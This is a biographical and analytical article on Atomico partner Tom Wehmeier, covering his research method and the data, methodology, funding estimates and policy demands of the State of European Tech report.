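# Tom Wehmeier: Atomico partner and founder of the State of European Tech report

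## From telecoms analyst to partner at Atomico

Tom Wehmeier is a partner at Atomico, a London venture capital firm, where he leads research as head of intelligence. Most people outside the firm know him through the State of European Tech, the annual report on European technology companies that he founded in 2015. Its latest edition came out on 18 November 2026 and put investment in European startups at $81 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges* (2026). Wehmeier came to venture capital from telecoms market research, and he still studies markets and advises the colleagues who evaluate companies for investment.

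### How a venture firm works

Venture capital is money that investors put into young private companies in return for shares, hoping that a few of the companies will grow very large. A venture firm, or general partner (GP), raises a fund, nearly all of it from limited partners (LPs) such as pension funds and wealthy families, and invests it over several years. It later tries to sell the shares to another company or on the stock market, and passes the proceeds to the LPs. The firm earns an annual fee and a cut of any profit, commonly a fifth.

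Most of the companies disappoint. A startup usually raises a small "seed" round first and, if it makes progress, a larger round called Series A. The early-stage investor Antler examined more than 81,000 funding rounds and found that fewer than one in ten seed-stage startups reached Series A, according to Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe's unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026). Some of the others will have found a buyer or lived on their own sales, but these outcomes rarely account for much of a fund's return.

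Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies, ignoring fees. Twelve fail completely and seven return only what the fund invested, which brings in $35 million. For the LPs to get three times their money, the last company has to return $265 million, or 53 times the fund's stake. If the fund still owns a tenth of that company, the company must be sold or listed at a valuation of $2.65 billion. The fund can lose at most $5 million on any one company, but missing the big winner would mean forgoing $265 million. A venture investor therefore has to ask early on whether a company's market could become large enough, and Wehmeier's job at Atomico is largely to help answer that question.

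Niklas Zennström, the co-founder of Skype, started Atomico in 2006, after the sale of Skype to eBay. Wehmeier said in a 2022 podcast, *Building a Resilient European Tech Ecosystem in 2022 and Beyond*, that Skype's founders had stayed in Europe despite pressure from investors. The podcast was produced by Orrick, a law firm that contributes to the annual report. According to Wehmeier, Atomico grew out of the convictions that great companies can come from anywhere and that European venture capital had room for a new kind of firm. He said the firm had about 70 people, $5 billion in assets and well over 20 "unicorns" (startups that reach a value of $1 billion) in its portfolio.

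Five years earlier the trade news site FinSMEs (2017) had counted about 80 investments, among them the games maker Supercell and the payments company Klarna. Atomico invests mainly in Europe but also elsewhere. Its 2025 announcements, collected in Atomico's *Insights*, include CADDi, a Japanese company that sells manufacturing software. The firm is large by European standards. Dina (2026), in *Vsquared takes its deep-tech bet to London*, presented a German deep-tech investor's opening of a London office in June 2026 as a challenge to two local giants, Atomico and Balderton.

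### Eight years in telecoms

Wehmeier earned a degree in European Studies at Cardiff University, according to *Tom Wehmeier*, his profile on the company staff directory The Org. He spent his whole career before Atomico at Informa Telecoms & Media, which sold market intelligence to phone companies and their suppliers. The company employed 90 analysts and researchers when it published *Mobile Industry Outlook* (2006), a survey of what the industry saw as its open questions, such as whether 3G would reach a mass market.

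According to an unsigned online CV, *Tom Wehmeier*, he joined Informa as a researcher in 2005 and became a senior analyst in 2006 and principal analyst in 2007. He was also global head of telco strategy from 2009 to 2013. These dates are less reliable than a statement from Informa or Atomico would be, but the total is consistent with the eight years as a telecoms analyst given in an older biography, VCDir's *Tom Wehmeier*. As head of strategy, according to the CV, he led 20 analysts across Europe and the Americas, sat on the management board and was responsible for a multimillion-pound budget. He wrote and spoke about mobile networks, smartphones, mobile data pricing and spectrum regulation.

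Those years included the arrival of the iPhone and the first 4G networks. In *Tom Wehmeier*, his profile on Atomico's website, he recalls seeing up close how everything moved to mobile, and traces his interest in technology to that experience. He writes that he had never really considered a career in venture capital, and that Atomico "took a chance on me as an outsider to the industry". He was much less of an outsider to the analysis that investors need. His CV lists business modelling and commercial due diligence among his specialisms at Informa. Commercial due diligence means checking a company's market and competitors for a potential buyer or investor, which is close to what he went on to do at Atomico.

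### Atomico and his titles

According to his CV, he joined Atomico in 2013 as vice-president for research and became principal and head of research in 2015. The firm made him a partner on 6 September 2017. Its announcement, Atomico's *Our Secret Weapon* (2017), refers to his work there over "the past four years", which supports the 2013 start date. Venture firms mostly give partnerships to people who lead investments, but Atomico called his role non-traditional and said it had created the role to keep its investors in touch with the market.

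Wehmeier was head of research at the time of the promotion and head of insights by the Orrick podcast in 2022. Startups Magazine still called him head of insights when it covered the report's 2024 edition. He is now head of intelligence, a title used by Euronews (2025) in November and by *Tom Wehmeier* (2025), his speaker page at Slush, the Helsinki startup event that partners with Atomico on the report. His job probably stayed the same after this later change of title, since in Atomico's own profile the head of intelligence runs "our Insights team".

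### What a research partner does in an investment decision

In its promotional 2017 announcement, Atomico wrote that publicly championing European technology was "only a small part" of Wehmeier's job and that he mainly worked with the investment team. When colleagues evaluated a company, he told them which economic and technological trends affected it, how big its market might become and who its competitors were. He also helped them model "what if" scenarios, because Atomico thought anyone could find reasons for a company to fail, but working out how large it could become if things went well took more effort. The announcement describes him as advising the deal teams and does not credit him with any investments of his own.

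Wehmeier describes the method as framing "what you need to believe" for something to work at scale. It amounts to running a market forecast backwards. The company in the invented fund above had to be worth $2.65 billion. If investors value such companies at ten times their yearly sales, it needs sales of $265 million, and if each customer pays $1,000 a year, it needs 265,000 customers. Suppose only 200,000 businesses buy anything of the kind today. An analyst who measures the present market will turn the company down. One who works backwards asks what would bring in the missing customers, perhaps a lower price or a version that smaller firms could use, and then looks for evidence that it is likely. The deal team can then debate a few stated assumptions instead of accepting or rejecting a single figure for market size.

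He thinks investors misjudge markets mainly because of their own blind spots. He writes in the profile that many of Atomico's most expensive mistakes came from misjudging a market's potential, and that investors dismiss some markets altogether because nobody in the room has experience of them. He gives this as one reason for wanting more diversity in the industry.

### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

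His favourite example, from his former industry, telecoms, is that the consultancy McKinsey once estimated the total mobile phone market at 900,000 units. The forecast is real, but he doesn't mention its country or date.

In 1993 AT&T agreed to buy the mobile operator McCaw to get back into the cellular business, which it had let the regional phone companies take when it broke up in 1984. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T Will Buy McCaw Cellular for $12.6 Billion* recounted how a consultant's study in the early 1980s had predicted just 900,000 cellular subscribers in the United States by 2000. The study had apparently persuaded AT&T's executives to play the technology down.

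The newspaper did not name the consultant. The World Bank's *One cell phone for every two humans*, a much later blog post, names McKinsey and dates the forecast to 1980. Other accounts trace the number to AT&T itself. According to the company history *AT&T Wireless Services Inc*, the entrepreneur Craig McCaw found it in 1981 in projections AT&T had filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator. Sisodia, a business professor at George Mason University, attributed it to AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. These accounts could all be true if AT&T commissioned the figure and then used it in its own planning, but none of them establishes that.

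The Los Angeles Times, the company history and Sisodia all give the figure as a number for the United States. They are better evidence than a popular newsletter, So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, which presents it as a forecast for the whole world.

Wehmeier's point still holds after the correction, because even on the narrower reading the forecast was far too low. Commercial service began in October 1983, and the United States passed one million subscribers less than four years later, according to the trade paper RCR Wireless. That was about 13 years earlier than forecast. In December 2000 the FCC counted 109.5 million, about 120 times the forecast.

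The example also suits his method. In the newsletter's retelling, McKinsey doubted the market because of bulky handsets and poor batteries, and it later took off as prices fell and prepaid phones let people get service without a contract. An analyst in 1980 could have listed most of that as things one would need to believe. Judging how likely they were would have been much harder, and the method doesn't help with that.

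Telecoms forecasters erred in both directions. In *A finger in the airwaves?*, a mid-1990s paper from the International Telecommunication Union, Kelly found that equipment makers, network operators and consultancies had all consistently underestimated the mobile phone market. But Mallinson points out in *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE* that plenty of the same industry's forecasters overestimated two cordless phone systems, CT-2 and DECT, by orders of magnitude. Mallinson adds that people tend to forget forecasts that were too high, because everyone has moved on by the time the error shows. The forecast of 900,000 phones became famous partly because it was too low.

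Wehmeier describes himself as "annoyingly objective" and as a devil's advocate who always looks for the counter-view. But the example he gives is only of arguing for success. When somebody tells him that something won't work, he looks for the argument that it will. That habit is useful at a venture fund, which can lose more by passing on a company that succeeds than by backing one that fails. Others on a deal team can make the opposite case, but readers of his published research have to make it themselves.

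### Research apart from the annual report

By 2017 Wehmeier had written several other studies for Atomico. *Europe Meets China* covered opportunities in China's games market, described in the subtitle as the largest in the world. The subject was close to Atomico's own business because the firm had backed Supercell, a Finnish maker of mobile games, and had at one time kept an office in Beijing. Wehmeier and Stephen Thorne also produced a fortnightly update called Need-To-Know.

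Atomico describes his study of companies worth $1 billion or more outside the United States as the first such research on a global scale. The study addressed the belief on which Zennström founded the firm, that great companies can come from anywhere. A list of these companies is a fair test of that belief, because each one is evidence that such companies can grow outside Silicon Valley. An investor could not use the list to estimate the odds of success in a particular place without also counting the startups that failed there.

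Research of this kind also has a commercial use. According to Wehmeier's profile, his team's work is meant to improve the firm's decisions and inform its conversations with the people who matter most to it, such as founders and LPs. A study that makes European companies look promising, whether or not it is accurate, helps Atomico appeal to founders, who choose whose money to accept, and to LPs, who choose which firms to fund. Atomico has the same interest in the much larger annual report that Wehmeier had begun in 2015.

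## How the State of European Tech report is made

The State of European Tech started in 2015 as a set of PowerPoint slides. The tenth edition, in 2024, had more than 100 charts and almost 30,000 words of commentary, and came with a printed book and a documentary film, according to its credits page, Atomico's *SoET Community* (2024). Startups Magazine's *The State of European Tech 10th anniversary report* put its coverage at 41 countries. Capital Riesgo's *State of European Tech 2025 report* (2025) calls the November 2025 report the eleventh edition. Another edition came out in November 2026.

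Atomico believed Europe told its own story badly and wanted to tell a better one with data. The credits in Atomico's *State of European Tech 2025* (2025) describe Wehmeier as having long pushed for "a more ambitious and optimistic narrative". By 2025 he also wanted the report to influence policy. In an article that a blog reposted as *Atomico's State Of European Tech Report* (2025), TechCrunch called the 2025 edition "a piece of advocacy" and linked it to a wider turn to lobbying among European startups and investors. Wehmeier said it was "no longer enough to show how far we've come".

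### Who writes it

Wehmeier shares the work on the report, though TechCrunch called him its author. Atomico's credits for the 2024 and 2025 editions list him as founder and Sarah Guemouri and Hanna-Stina Sonts as co-authors. Both women work on Atomico's intelligence team, and the 2025 edition was Guemouri's seventh and Sonts's fifth. Slush contributed a researcher to both the 2024 and 2025 editions. In 2024, Gareth Carless, Atomico's data scientist, built SoETGPT, a tool to draft the first commentary on each chart. Sarah Drumm, a copywriter, wrote the 2025 text, which runs to more than 20,000 words.

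A sentence in the report is therefore weak evidence of what Wehmeier himself would say, even if he supports the general argument. Tech.eu and the French business site Journal du Net's *Méga-tours, croissance fulgurante, boom entrepreneurial* (2026) both credited the November 2026 edition to Atomico as a firm.

### From funding rounds to a yearly total

Most of the report's numbers come from other organisations. Dealroom, PitchBook and Crunchbase keep databases of private companies and their funding rounds. S&P Global Market Intelligence covers listed companies, Revelio Labs works from public employment records, and Invest Europe is the trade association of private equity and venture firms. Journal du Net listed all six as suppliers to the 2026 edition, along with a new one, Listen Labs.

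A database includes only disclosed rounds. Atomico notes that many founders, particularly in 2023, raised extra money in unannounced rounds because they did not want to reveal a lower valuation. The data will therefore tend to miss more money in a bad year than in a good one.

Atomico then excludes biotech, debt, lending capital and grants. The remaining total is a reasonable measure of venture capital, but a poorer measure of what a company has to spend if it also relies on loans or public grants. It also isn't always clear what counts as biotech. Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of Google DeepMind, uses AI to discover drugs. In 2025 Atomico listed Isomorphic's $600 million round among the highlights of deep tech (companies built on new science or engineering), but another analyst could have classed it as biotech and excluded it.

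The report also separates early-stage rounds from late-stage ones at a fixed threshold of $15 million. Rounds have grown, so some that investors would still call early-stage now count as late-stage, as Atomico acknowledges. Part of the apparent decline in early-stage rounds therefore comes from the threshold.

The data for the 2025 edition stopped at 30 September. European startups had raised $33 billion in those nine months, and Atomico projected $44 billion for the year, which is the same pace continued for twelve months. This calculation assumes that the last quarter will match the average of the first three. Tech.eu's *Trends*, a page of funding statistics, shows that fourth-quarter funding averaged €9.2 billion between 2010 and 2025, while the other quarters averaged €10.2 billion. If 2025 followed that pattern, the projection would be about 3% too high.

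One big deal can matter far more than the season. Isomorphic Labs raised $5 billion in November 2026, according to Tech.eu's *European tech funding nearly doubles to €11.9B in November* (2026). If Atomico projected its $81 billion for 2026 as before, it allowed about $20 billion for the last quarter, and this deal would account for a quarter of that. The deal wouldn't count if Atomico treated the company as biotech.

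Extrapolation can also inflate a total by scaling up a deal that will not happen again. OpenAI's $40 billion round fell within the first nine months of 2025, and scaling it to a full year would have added $13 billion that nobody had raised. Atomico left the round out when it extrapolated the American total, which was sensible but required a judgment about which deals are exceptional.

Deals and companies also appear in the databases late. Atomico corrects its count of new founders for this delay by comparing snapshots of the same database. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the database showed 12,000 new founders for one year when that year's report went to press, and 18,000 for the same year twelve months later. The count grew by a factor of 1.5, so if the database now shows 18,000 for the current year, the analyst forecasts 27,000. The correction works as long as the delay stays the same.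 If founders are now added to the database sooner, the forecast will overstate growth.

Atomico put the number of new founders in 2025 at more than 27,000, a record, but its numbers for both 2024 and 2025 were forecasts. In their forewords, HSBC Innovation Banking and Slush repeated the resulting 35% rise in company creation as fact. The notes to the funding totals mention extrapolation but no correction for late reporting, although the report says elsewhere that the newest early-stage rounds are probably undercounted.

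More than 2,500 founders, investors and others answered the report's survey in 2025, according to Sifted's *10 key findings from Atomico’s State of European Tech report* (2025). They chose whether to take part, so the margin of error for a random sample of that size, about two percentage points, does not apply. People who follow Atomico or attend Slush are presumably more likely to answer than founders who have given up or moved to California, and a larger survey of the same kind would not correct for this.

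Comparisons between years are risky because different people may have answered each survey. The share of respondents who felt more optimistic than twelve months before rose from 34% in 2024 to 50% in 2025. The question also asks about a change in mood, so someone who is still pessimistic, but less so than a year earlier, can truthfully answer "more optimistic". Atomico described the 2025 result as among the highest levels of optimism in a decade, but the announcement in Capital Riesgo called it the highest.

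### Why $44 billion became $50 billion

According to Journal du Net, the 2026 edition put European startup funding at $50 billion for 2025 and projected $81 billion for 2026, a rise of 62%. A year earlier, Atomico had expected $44 billion for 2025. The 2026 projection is 84% higher than that earlier estimate.

A rush of deals after the cut-off probably does not explain the extra $6 billion. Startups would have had to raise $17 billion in the last quarter of 2025, after averaging $11 billion a quarter in the first three. Excluding debt and grants, Tech.eu counted €14 billion, €12 billion and €15 billion in the first three quarters and €14 billion in the last. Tech.eu covers a wider set of companies than Atomico, but a jump of more than half would probably have shown up in its count.

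Late reporting is a better explanation for the revision. City AM's *Defence and AI drive Europe's venture capital rebound* gave PitchBook's total for 2025 as €66 billion, up 5% on the year before. By April, PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (Rajan and Allaway, 2026) put it at €68.8 billion, 10% above 2024. Dealroom's figures also suggest late reporting. In a joint report with Dealroom, the NATO Innovation Fund (2026) put the growth of European venture capital in 2025 at 16%, while Atomico had projected 7%. Atomico's projection implies a total of about $41 billion for 2024, and 16% growth would bring that to nearly $48 billion for 2025. If Dealroom and Atomico were counting the same kinds of deal, more than half of the revision had appeared by February.

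Late reporting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it normally adds deals, and Atomico's figure for 2024 fell. The 2024 edition projected $45 billion for that year, as Startups Magazine reported, about $4 billion more than the 2025 edition implies. A weak autumn didn't cause the fall either, at least on Tech.eu's numbers, which were better for the last quarter of 2024 than the average of the other three. Atomico or its data supplier had probably reclassified or deleted some deals. Orrick's foreword to the 2025 edition called the projected $44 billion "steady year-over-year", which would fit the older figure for 2024 better than the revised one. A change in what counts may also explain part of the $6 billion.

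The best estimate of growth depends on why the 2025 figure rose. If late reporting raised it, the 2026 figure will rise as well, and the fair comparison is between two estimates made at the same stage, which gives 84%. If Atomico widened its definition, 62% is the better number. Late reporting probably explains most of the increase, so 62% may well be too low as a measure of growth in Atomico's own data. Tech.eu's broader count, again without debt and grants, rose 39%, from €41 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to €57 billion in the same period of 2026. Funding clearly surged in 2026, but the growth rate depends on the method used to measure it.

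### How much of the money went to AI

The counts of AI funding are further apart. In its foreword to the 2025 edition, Slush wrote that Europe had raised $14 billion for AI "this year", compared with $146 billion in the United States. *State of AI in Europe* (2026), by Dealroom and the technology investor Prosus, later put Europe's 2025 total at $21.8 billion, 56% more than Slush's figure.

Slush did not specify whether its figure covered nine months or twelve. If it covered nine, a full year at the same pace would come to $18.7 billion, and a revision as large as the one to total funding would raise that to about $21 billion, almost matching Dealroom's figure. But the American figure of $146 billion makes a nine-month period doubtful. American technology companies of every kind raised $177 billion in those nine months, so AI would account for 82% of the total. If the $146 billion is an estimate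 for the full year, the share is about two-thirds, which is more plausible.

Different definitions therefore probably explain much of the gap. Dealroom and Prosus wrote that three-quarters of European AI investment goes to applications in areas such as health, energy, defence and financial technology. An analyst who counts companies that use AI to design drugs will get a larger total than one who counts mainly model developers or has already excluded biotech.

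Two careful counts of European AI funding in 2026 differ widely. Rajan and Allaway classed 61.3% of European venture funding in the first quarter, or €13.4 billion, as AI. Tech.eu's *More capital, fewer deals* (2026) put AI at only €5.9 billion for the whole first half of the year. It ranked AI as one sector alongside fintech and healthtech, so it presumably counted medical AI companies as healthtech.

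Dealroom's $21.8 billion is based on a broader definition of AI, which would raise the American total too. Comparing it with Slush's $146 billion therefore doesn't show that Europe is less far behind than Slush reported.

### A peak or a low point

Debt causes the sharpest disagreement about funding. Tech.eu reported €50.1 billion for the first half of 2024, the highest of the three first halves it compared, while Atomico wrote that funding "truly bottomed out" in 2024.

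Tech.eu's own statistics reconcile the two. Companies raised only about €25 billion in that half-year, excluding debt and grants. The other €25 billion is about equal to the debt Tech.eu recorded for all of 2024. More than half of that debt was loans to three industrial companies early that year: €4.6 billion to the battery maker Northvolt, €4.5 billion to the steel company Stegra and €4.4 billion to Automotive Cells Company, another battery maker. Without debt, Tech.eu's total for 2024 is its lowest since 2019, so Atomico's description is accurate for the kind of funding it measures.

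| Count of European funding | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomico, 2025 edition | about $41 billion (implied) | $44 billion (projected) | +7% |
| Rajan and Allaway | €62.3 billion | €68.8 billion | +10% |
| Tech.eu, without debt | €49 billion | €56 billion | +14% |
| Tech.eu, with debt | €74 billion | €72 billion | −3% |

Leaving debt out makes sense for a report on venture capital, since a lender to a steel plant gets interest rather than shares. Atomico separately estimates venture debt at $5.6 billion for 2025, which it calls a record. Tech.eu's much larger debt total fell that year, from €25 billion to €16 billion, because it includes the industrial loans.

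### Who pays for it and who gains

Atomico invests in the market it measures. In the 2025 edition, it set a target of raising European venture investment from 0.17% of GDP to 1% by 2030. Reaching that target would bring nearly six times as much money, relative to GDP, into the business from which Atomico earns its fees. Companies Atomico has invested in also appear in the report. State of European Tech 2025 names one of them, the translation company DeepL, among Europe's "next wave of outlier founders". It does not mention the investment there, although Atomico's description of itself near the front of the report includes DeepL.

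The 2025 sponsors sell to the same companies. Orrick gives startups and their investors legal advice, HSBC Innovation Banking provides banking, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power. Slush, the fourth partner, is a non-profit, but its event depends on founders and investors wanting to meet. AWS used its foreword to promote its chips and its European cloud service. In the body of the report, an HSBC executive calls venture debt "a core pillar of Europe's capital mix". The State of European Tech report itself was less positive, and predicted that demand for venture debt might taper as other funding returned.

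Atomico has a good answer to the suspicion that all this biases the results. The raw data come mostly from outside firms that sell the same data to other customers. The notes under the charts give the cut-off date and the exclusions in enough detail for a reader to rebuild the $44 billion figure from the $33 billion one. Some findings are unwelcome to Atomico or its sponsors. Sifted highlighted the continued decline of climate technology and a growing gender gap in funding. The State of European Tech also says that European companies and governments spend $2 trillion a year on IT, mostly with American vendors, including AWS. The funding projection for 2024 turned out too high and the one for 2025 too low, so the errors have not consistently favoured Europe.

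The report uses outside data, but Atomico still chooses which charts to print and what to conclude from them. Many of the gloomy findings, such as the shortage of late-stage funding, support a call for more investment. Invest Europe, which supplies some of the data, also represents the investors who would benefit.

The State of European Tech report is least careful with numbers that support its recommendations. It urges governments to buy more from innovative companies, and says that each extra percentage point of public procurement spent this way could raise GDP per head by 15%, and that five points could double it. The report also says that Europe spends 9% of procurement on innovation and South Korea 25%. If each of those 16 extra points raised GDP per head by 15%, compounded, South Korea's would be about nine times Europe's, but it is actually close to the EU's.

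## What Wehmeier argues about capital, AI and regulation

When Wehmeier started the report in 2015, he wanted to settle whether Europe could produce large technology companies. He recalled in his 2022 podcast with Orrick that investors, journalists and policymakers kept telling Atomico that Europeans lacked ambition, talent and appetite for risk. He thought these beliefs were false and that data could correct them.

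By 2022, Wehmeier had data showing how quickly European technology had grown. The sector's companies had taken decades to reach a combined value of $1 trillion, in December 2018, but only three more years to reach $3 trillion. Startups had raised more than $100 billion in 2021, ten times as much as in 2015, and nearly every leading American fund was investing in Europe. Wehmeier joked that the report had almost succeeded too well, because the new money brought Atomico more competition.

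Much of that money then left, and Atomico's funding estimate for 2025 was less than half the 2021 total. In November 2025 Wehmeier and his co-author Sarah Guemouri presented the new edition at Slush and valued European technology at nearly $4 trillion, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The Sovereignty Paradox* (2025). The most recent trillion had taken almost four years to add.

The same month he told TechCrunch, in the article reposted as *Atomico's State Of European Tech Report*, that Atomico should also use its findings "to point the way forward". In 2022 he had already named influencing policy as one of the report's purposes, along with encouraging founders to stay in Europe and helping fund managers persuade LPs. In 2025 he and his co-authors added a list of demands, with targets for judging progress.

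TechCrunch's *European tech gets political*, the same article under its original title, warned of a backlash if the startup lobby became too closely tied to particular parties. Parties also disagree on some of Atomico's demands, such as steering pension savings into venture capital.

### Four demands and a Scorecard

Atomico named its demands Fix the Friction, Empower Talent, Fund the Future and Champion Risk, and made three proposals under each.

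Under Fix the Friction, Atomico wants a single company form for the whole EU, rules tested on startups before they take effect, and an easier path from university research to a company. Under Empower Talent, it proposes simpler employee share options, a fast-track visa and easier moves between European countries. Under Fund the Future, it asks pension funds, insurers and sovereign funds to invest more in European innovation, and households to invest some of their €10 trillion in savings. It also wants one stock market for growth companies. Europe's listed technology companies are worth $1.7 trillion and trade on 36 exchanges, while American exchanges list $37 trillion. Under Champion Risk, Atomico wants insolvency law to let founders start again sooner, governments and large companies to buy more from startups, and the public to be kinder about failure.

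Atomico describes the problems and solutions as "already well known or in active discussion" and wants founders and investors to support existing campaigns.

Champion Risk, the 2025 report's call for a stronger risk culture, is somewhat at odds with the report's origins. In 2022 Wehmeier listed "no risk appetite" among the false stereotypes about Europe. He could reply that the stereotype was about founders, while the 2025 complaint is mainly about their customers and the law. According to Atomico, 20% of European corporations actively engage with startups, compared with 50% in the United States. But Atomico also writes that failure still carries a stigma in Europe, which is close to what the sceptics said in 2015.

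The European Tech Scorecard attaches at least one number to each demand.

| Demand | Measure | 2025 | Target for 2030 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the Friction | Founders who find the policy environment supportive | 18% | over 75% | down |
| Empower Talent | Europe's share of new startups worldwide | 27% | 30% | flat |
| Fund the Future | Venture investment as a share of GDP | 0.17% | 1% | flat |
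| Fund the Future | Europe's share of global exit value | 10% | 30% | down |
| Champion Risk | Share of public procurement spent on innovation | 9% | over 20% | flat |

The targets differ greatly in difficulty. Europe is three percentage points short on new startups, but its true world share is probably lower because Atomico leaves China out of its founder counts for lack of reliable data. Exit value is what companies fetch when their owners sell them or list them on a stock market. A 30% share of the 2025 world total would have been about $182 billion. Wehmeier put European exits at $275 billion for 2021, a boom year, so Europe has passed that amount before.

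Founders' approval has the most room to rise, and 70% of the founders surveyed called the environment restrictive. But their approval is a questionable target for lawmakers, because founders judge rules by their effect on startups. A rule that protects workers or consumers may be worth having even if most founders dislike it.

### What 1% of GDP would mean

If $44 billion was 0.17% of European GDP, 1% would be about $260 billion a year, more than twice what startups raised in the record year of 2021. A rate of 1% would also exceed the American rate, which Atomico put at 0.74% of GDP in 2025, or 0.61% without OpenAI's $40 billion round. Atomico called it a year of "US exceptionalism". The United Kingdom and Ireland, the strongest European region, reached 0.35%.

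The $81 billion projected for 2026 would bring Europe to roughly 0.3% of GDP. Investment would then have to grow by about 34% a year to reach 1% by 2030, and faster if GDP grows too.

Atomico's main proposal for raising the money is to draw on pension funds. It reports that European pension funds put 0.009% of their assets into venture capital in 2024, compared with 0.028% for American funds. It estimates that matching the American rate would bring in another $210 billion over ten years. That averages $21 billion a year, about a tenth of the extra $216 billion a year the target requires. Atomico accepts that pension money alone would not be enough.

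Even the $21 billion is hard to derive from those percentages. They differ by 0.019% of assets, so European pension funds would need to hold about $110 trillion, more than four times Europe's GDP, for that difference to equal $21 billion. They actually hold a small fraction of that. Atomico may have made another assumption, but growth in pension savings could not plausibly explain the discrepancy.

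Atomico has stronger evidence than this estimate for the case for more capital. Among companies founded in 2016, it found that European ones were nearly as likely as American ones to raise some money, but only half as likely to raise $50 million. Among companies that had raised similar amounts, European ones became billion-dollar companies about as often as American ones. Atomico concluded that Europe would probably produce as many of these companies as America if it had as much capital. More than 60% of founders who had moved their headquarters, or thought about it, also gave access to capital as a reason, more than cited customers or regulation.

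This is a good answer to the people who told Wehmeier in 2015 that Europeans could not build large companies, but it is weaker evidence about what another $216 billion a year would achieve. Investors choose whom to back, so the European companies that have raised $250 million were probably among the best available, and the next-best companies might do less with the same money. A large round also usually comes with a high valuation, so a company's billion-dollar status may partly reflect the round itself.

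Atomico also wants more of the money to be European. Investors from outside Europe supplied 49% of European growth funding in the first nine months of 2025, up from 44% a year earlier. *Sequoia's London Exit Not a Sign US Investors Are Souring on Europe* (Krudy, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that American firms were providing 70% of all European venture capital by November 2026. The two shares may not be comparable, since counting the full value of every round an American firm joined gives a higher number than counting American money alone. Atomico calls overseas investors "essential and valued" but worries that companies that depend on them may eventually move.

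### AI and "agency and choice"

Wehmeier told Euronews in November 2025 that sovereignty in technology "isn't about protectionism, it's about agency and choice". He said Europe should have the skills, confidence and money to act independently and to lead on its own terms. The report uses almost the same wording, but refers to the freedom to "partner" rather than "lead" on Europe's own terms.

In the report, Atomico opposes forcing companies to use a "Eurostack", a full set of European substitutes for foreign technology, and points to the poor results of Gaia-X, the EU's federated cloud project. It would rather see more companies like ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. Other countries cannot easily do without ASML, so it gives Europe bargaining power that a copy of an American cloud service would not.

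AWS, which sponsors the report, uses "sovereignty" more narrowly. Its "European Sovereign Cloud" keeps customers' data in the EU, under EU law. Elsewhere in the report, Atomico writes that people too often reduce sovereignty to control over data.

Choice, in Wehmeier's sense, requires alternatives that a company could switch to, and Europe has few in AI computing. The United States had 75% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in 2025 and Europe had 7%, according to figures that Atomico took from the research group Epoch AI. The data covered only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. When Atomico asked survey respondents which company they would most like to join forces with, the most popular answers included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

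AI companies took 31% of European funding in 2025, or about $14 billion of the projected $44 billion. This matches the figure in Slush's foreword, which suggests that Slush was estimating the full year. Atomico expected American investment in AI to reach $119 billion even without the OpenAI round. It sees European investors' preference for applications, in fields such as healthcare and industrial automation, as "both a constraint and a strength" because Europe has less money for training large models but many companies with deep knowledge of an industry. Of the AI founders who began their careers in Europe, 81% now build there, up from 74% in 2016.

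The survey respondents were evenly divided on whether Europe could define its technological future on its own terms in the age of AI, with 35% saying yes, 36% saying no and 29% saying it was too early to tell. The "yes" option was labelled "Europe has the potential to lead", which combines independence with leadership, so respondents who expected Europe to stay independent without leading had no obvious answer to pick.

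Atomico found that people who were confident about AI were also the most optimistic about European technology in general, and concluded that success in AI was crucial to the wider mood. That conclusion doesn't follow, because people who are optimistic by temperament may answer both questions positively.

In 2025 Atomico thought European money was spread too thinly. The ten largest rounds took about 22% of European funding that year, down from 27% in 2016, while the share taken by the ten largest rounds in the United States rose from 19% to 45%. Atomico saw some resilience in the European pattern but thought it made the bets too small to create global leaders, and it called for "stacking capital behind winners". The emphasis changed in the 2026 edition, and Tech.eu reported in November 2026 that Atomico regarded the concentration of capital as a challenge for startups.

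By then, investors had moved far in the direction Atomico had recommended. Tech.eu counted just over 1,740 deals in the first half of 2026, down from around 2,000 a year earlier, while the average deal, including debt, grew from about €17 million to €25 million. Rajan and Allaway found that deals above €25 million made up 79.2% of the total value in PitchBook's first-quarter data. AI's share for the year had reached 68% by November, Krudy reported, above PitchBook's original forecast of 50%.

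Atomico could, without contradiction, want both larger rounds for the best companies and no fewer rounds for everyone else. Total funding rose in early 2026, but investors did not provide both.

### The 28th regime and the AI Act

Atomico's most specific request to lawmakers is for the 28th regime, which would let startups choose a single European company form. A startup that expands across the EU currently has to deal with up to 27 national legal systems when it raises money, hires people or grants them shares. By the time the 2025 edition came out, more than 15,000 people had signed a petition for the regime organised by the campaign EU-INC.

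The European Commission had promised a proposal for early 2026 but had not said whether it would be a regulation or a directive. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive leaves each country to write its own version into national law. Atomico argued that a directive would preserve the differences the reform was supposed to remove.

A proposal followed, called EU Inc. By 20 November 2026, the startup ecosystem it was meant to serve was calling for it to be withdrawn and replaced with a new version, according to Tech.eu's *Startup ecosystem calls to withdraw and re-table EU Inc proposal* (2026). Atomico had warned a year earlier that the design and execution of the planned laws would matter most.

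It cited the EU AI Act as an example of what can go wrong. The Act came into force in August 2024 and sets duties according to the harm an AI system could do. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and requires checks on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of general-purpose models have separate obligations. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

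In the 2025 edition, Atomico wrote that lawmakers had shaped the AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, in ways that left startups "feeling like an afterthought". It concluded that founders should get involved earlier, while lawmakers are still drafting, but did not call for the AI Act's repeal. AWS was more complimentary in its foreword, crediting Europe's commitment to safety, privacy and transparency with shaping global standards.

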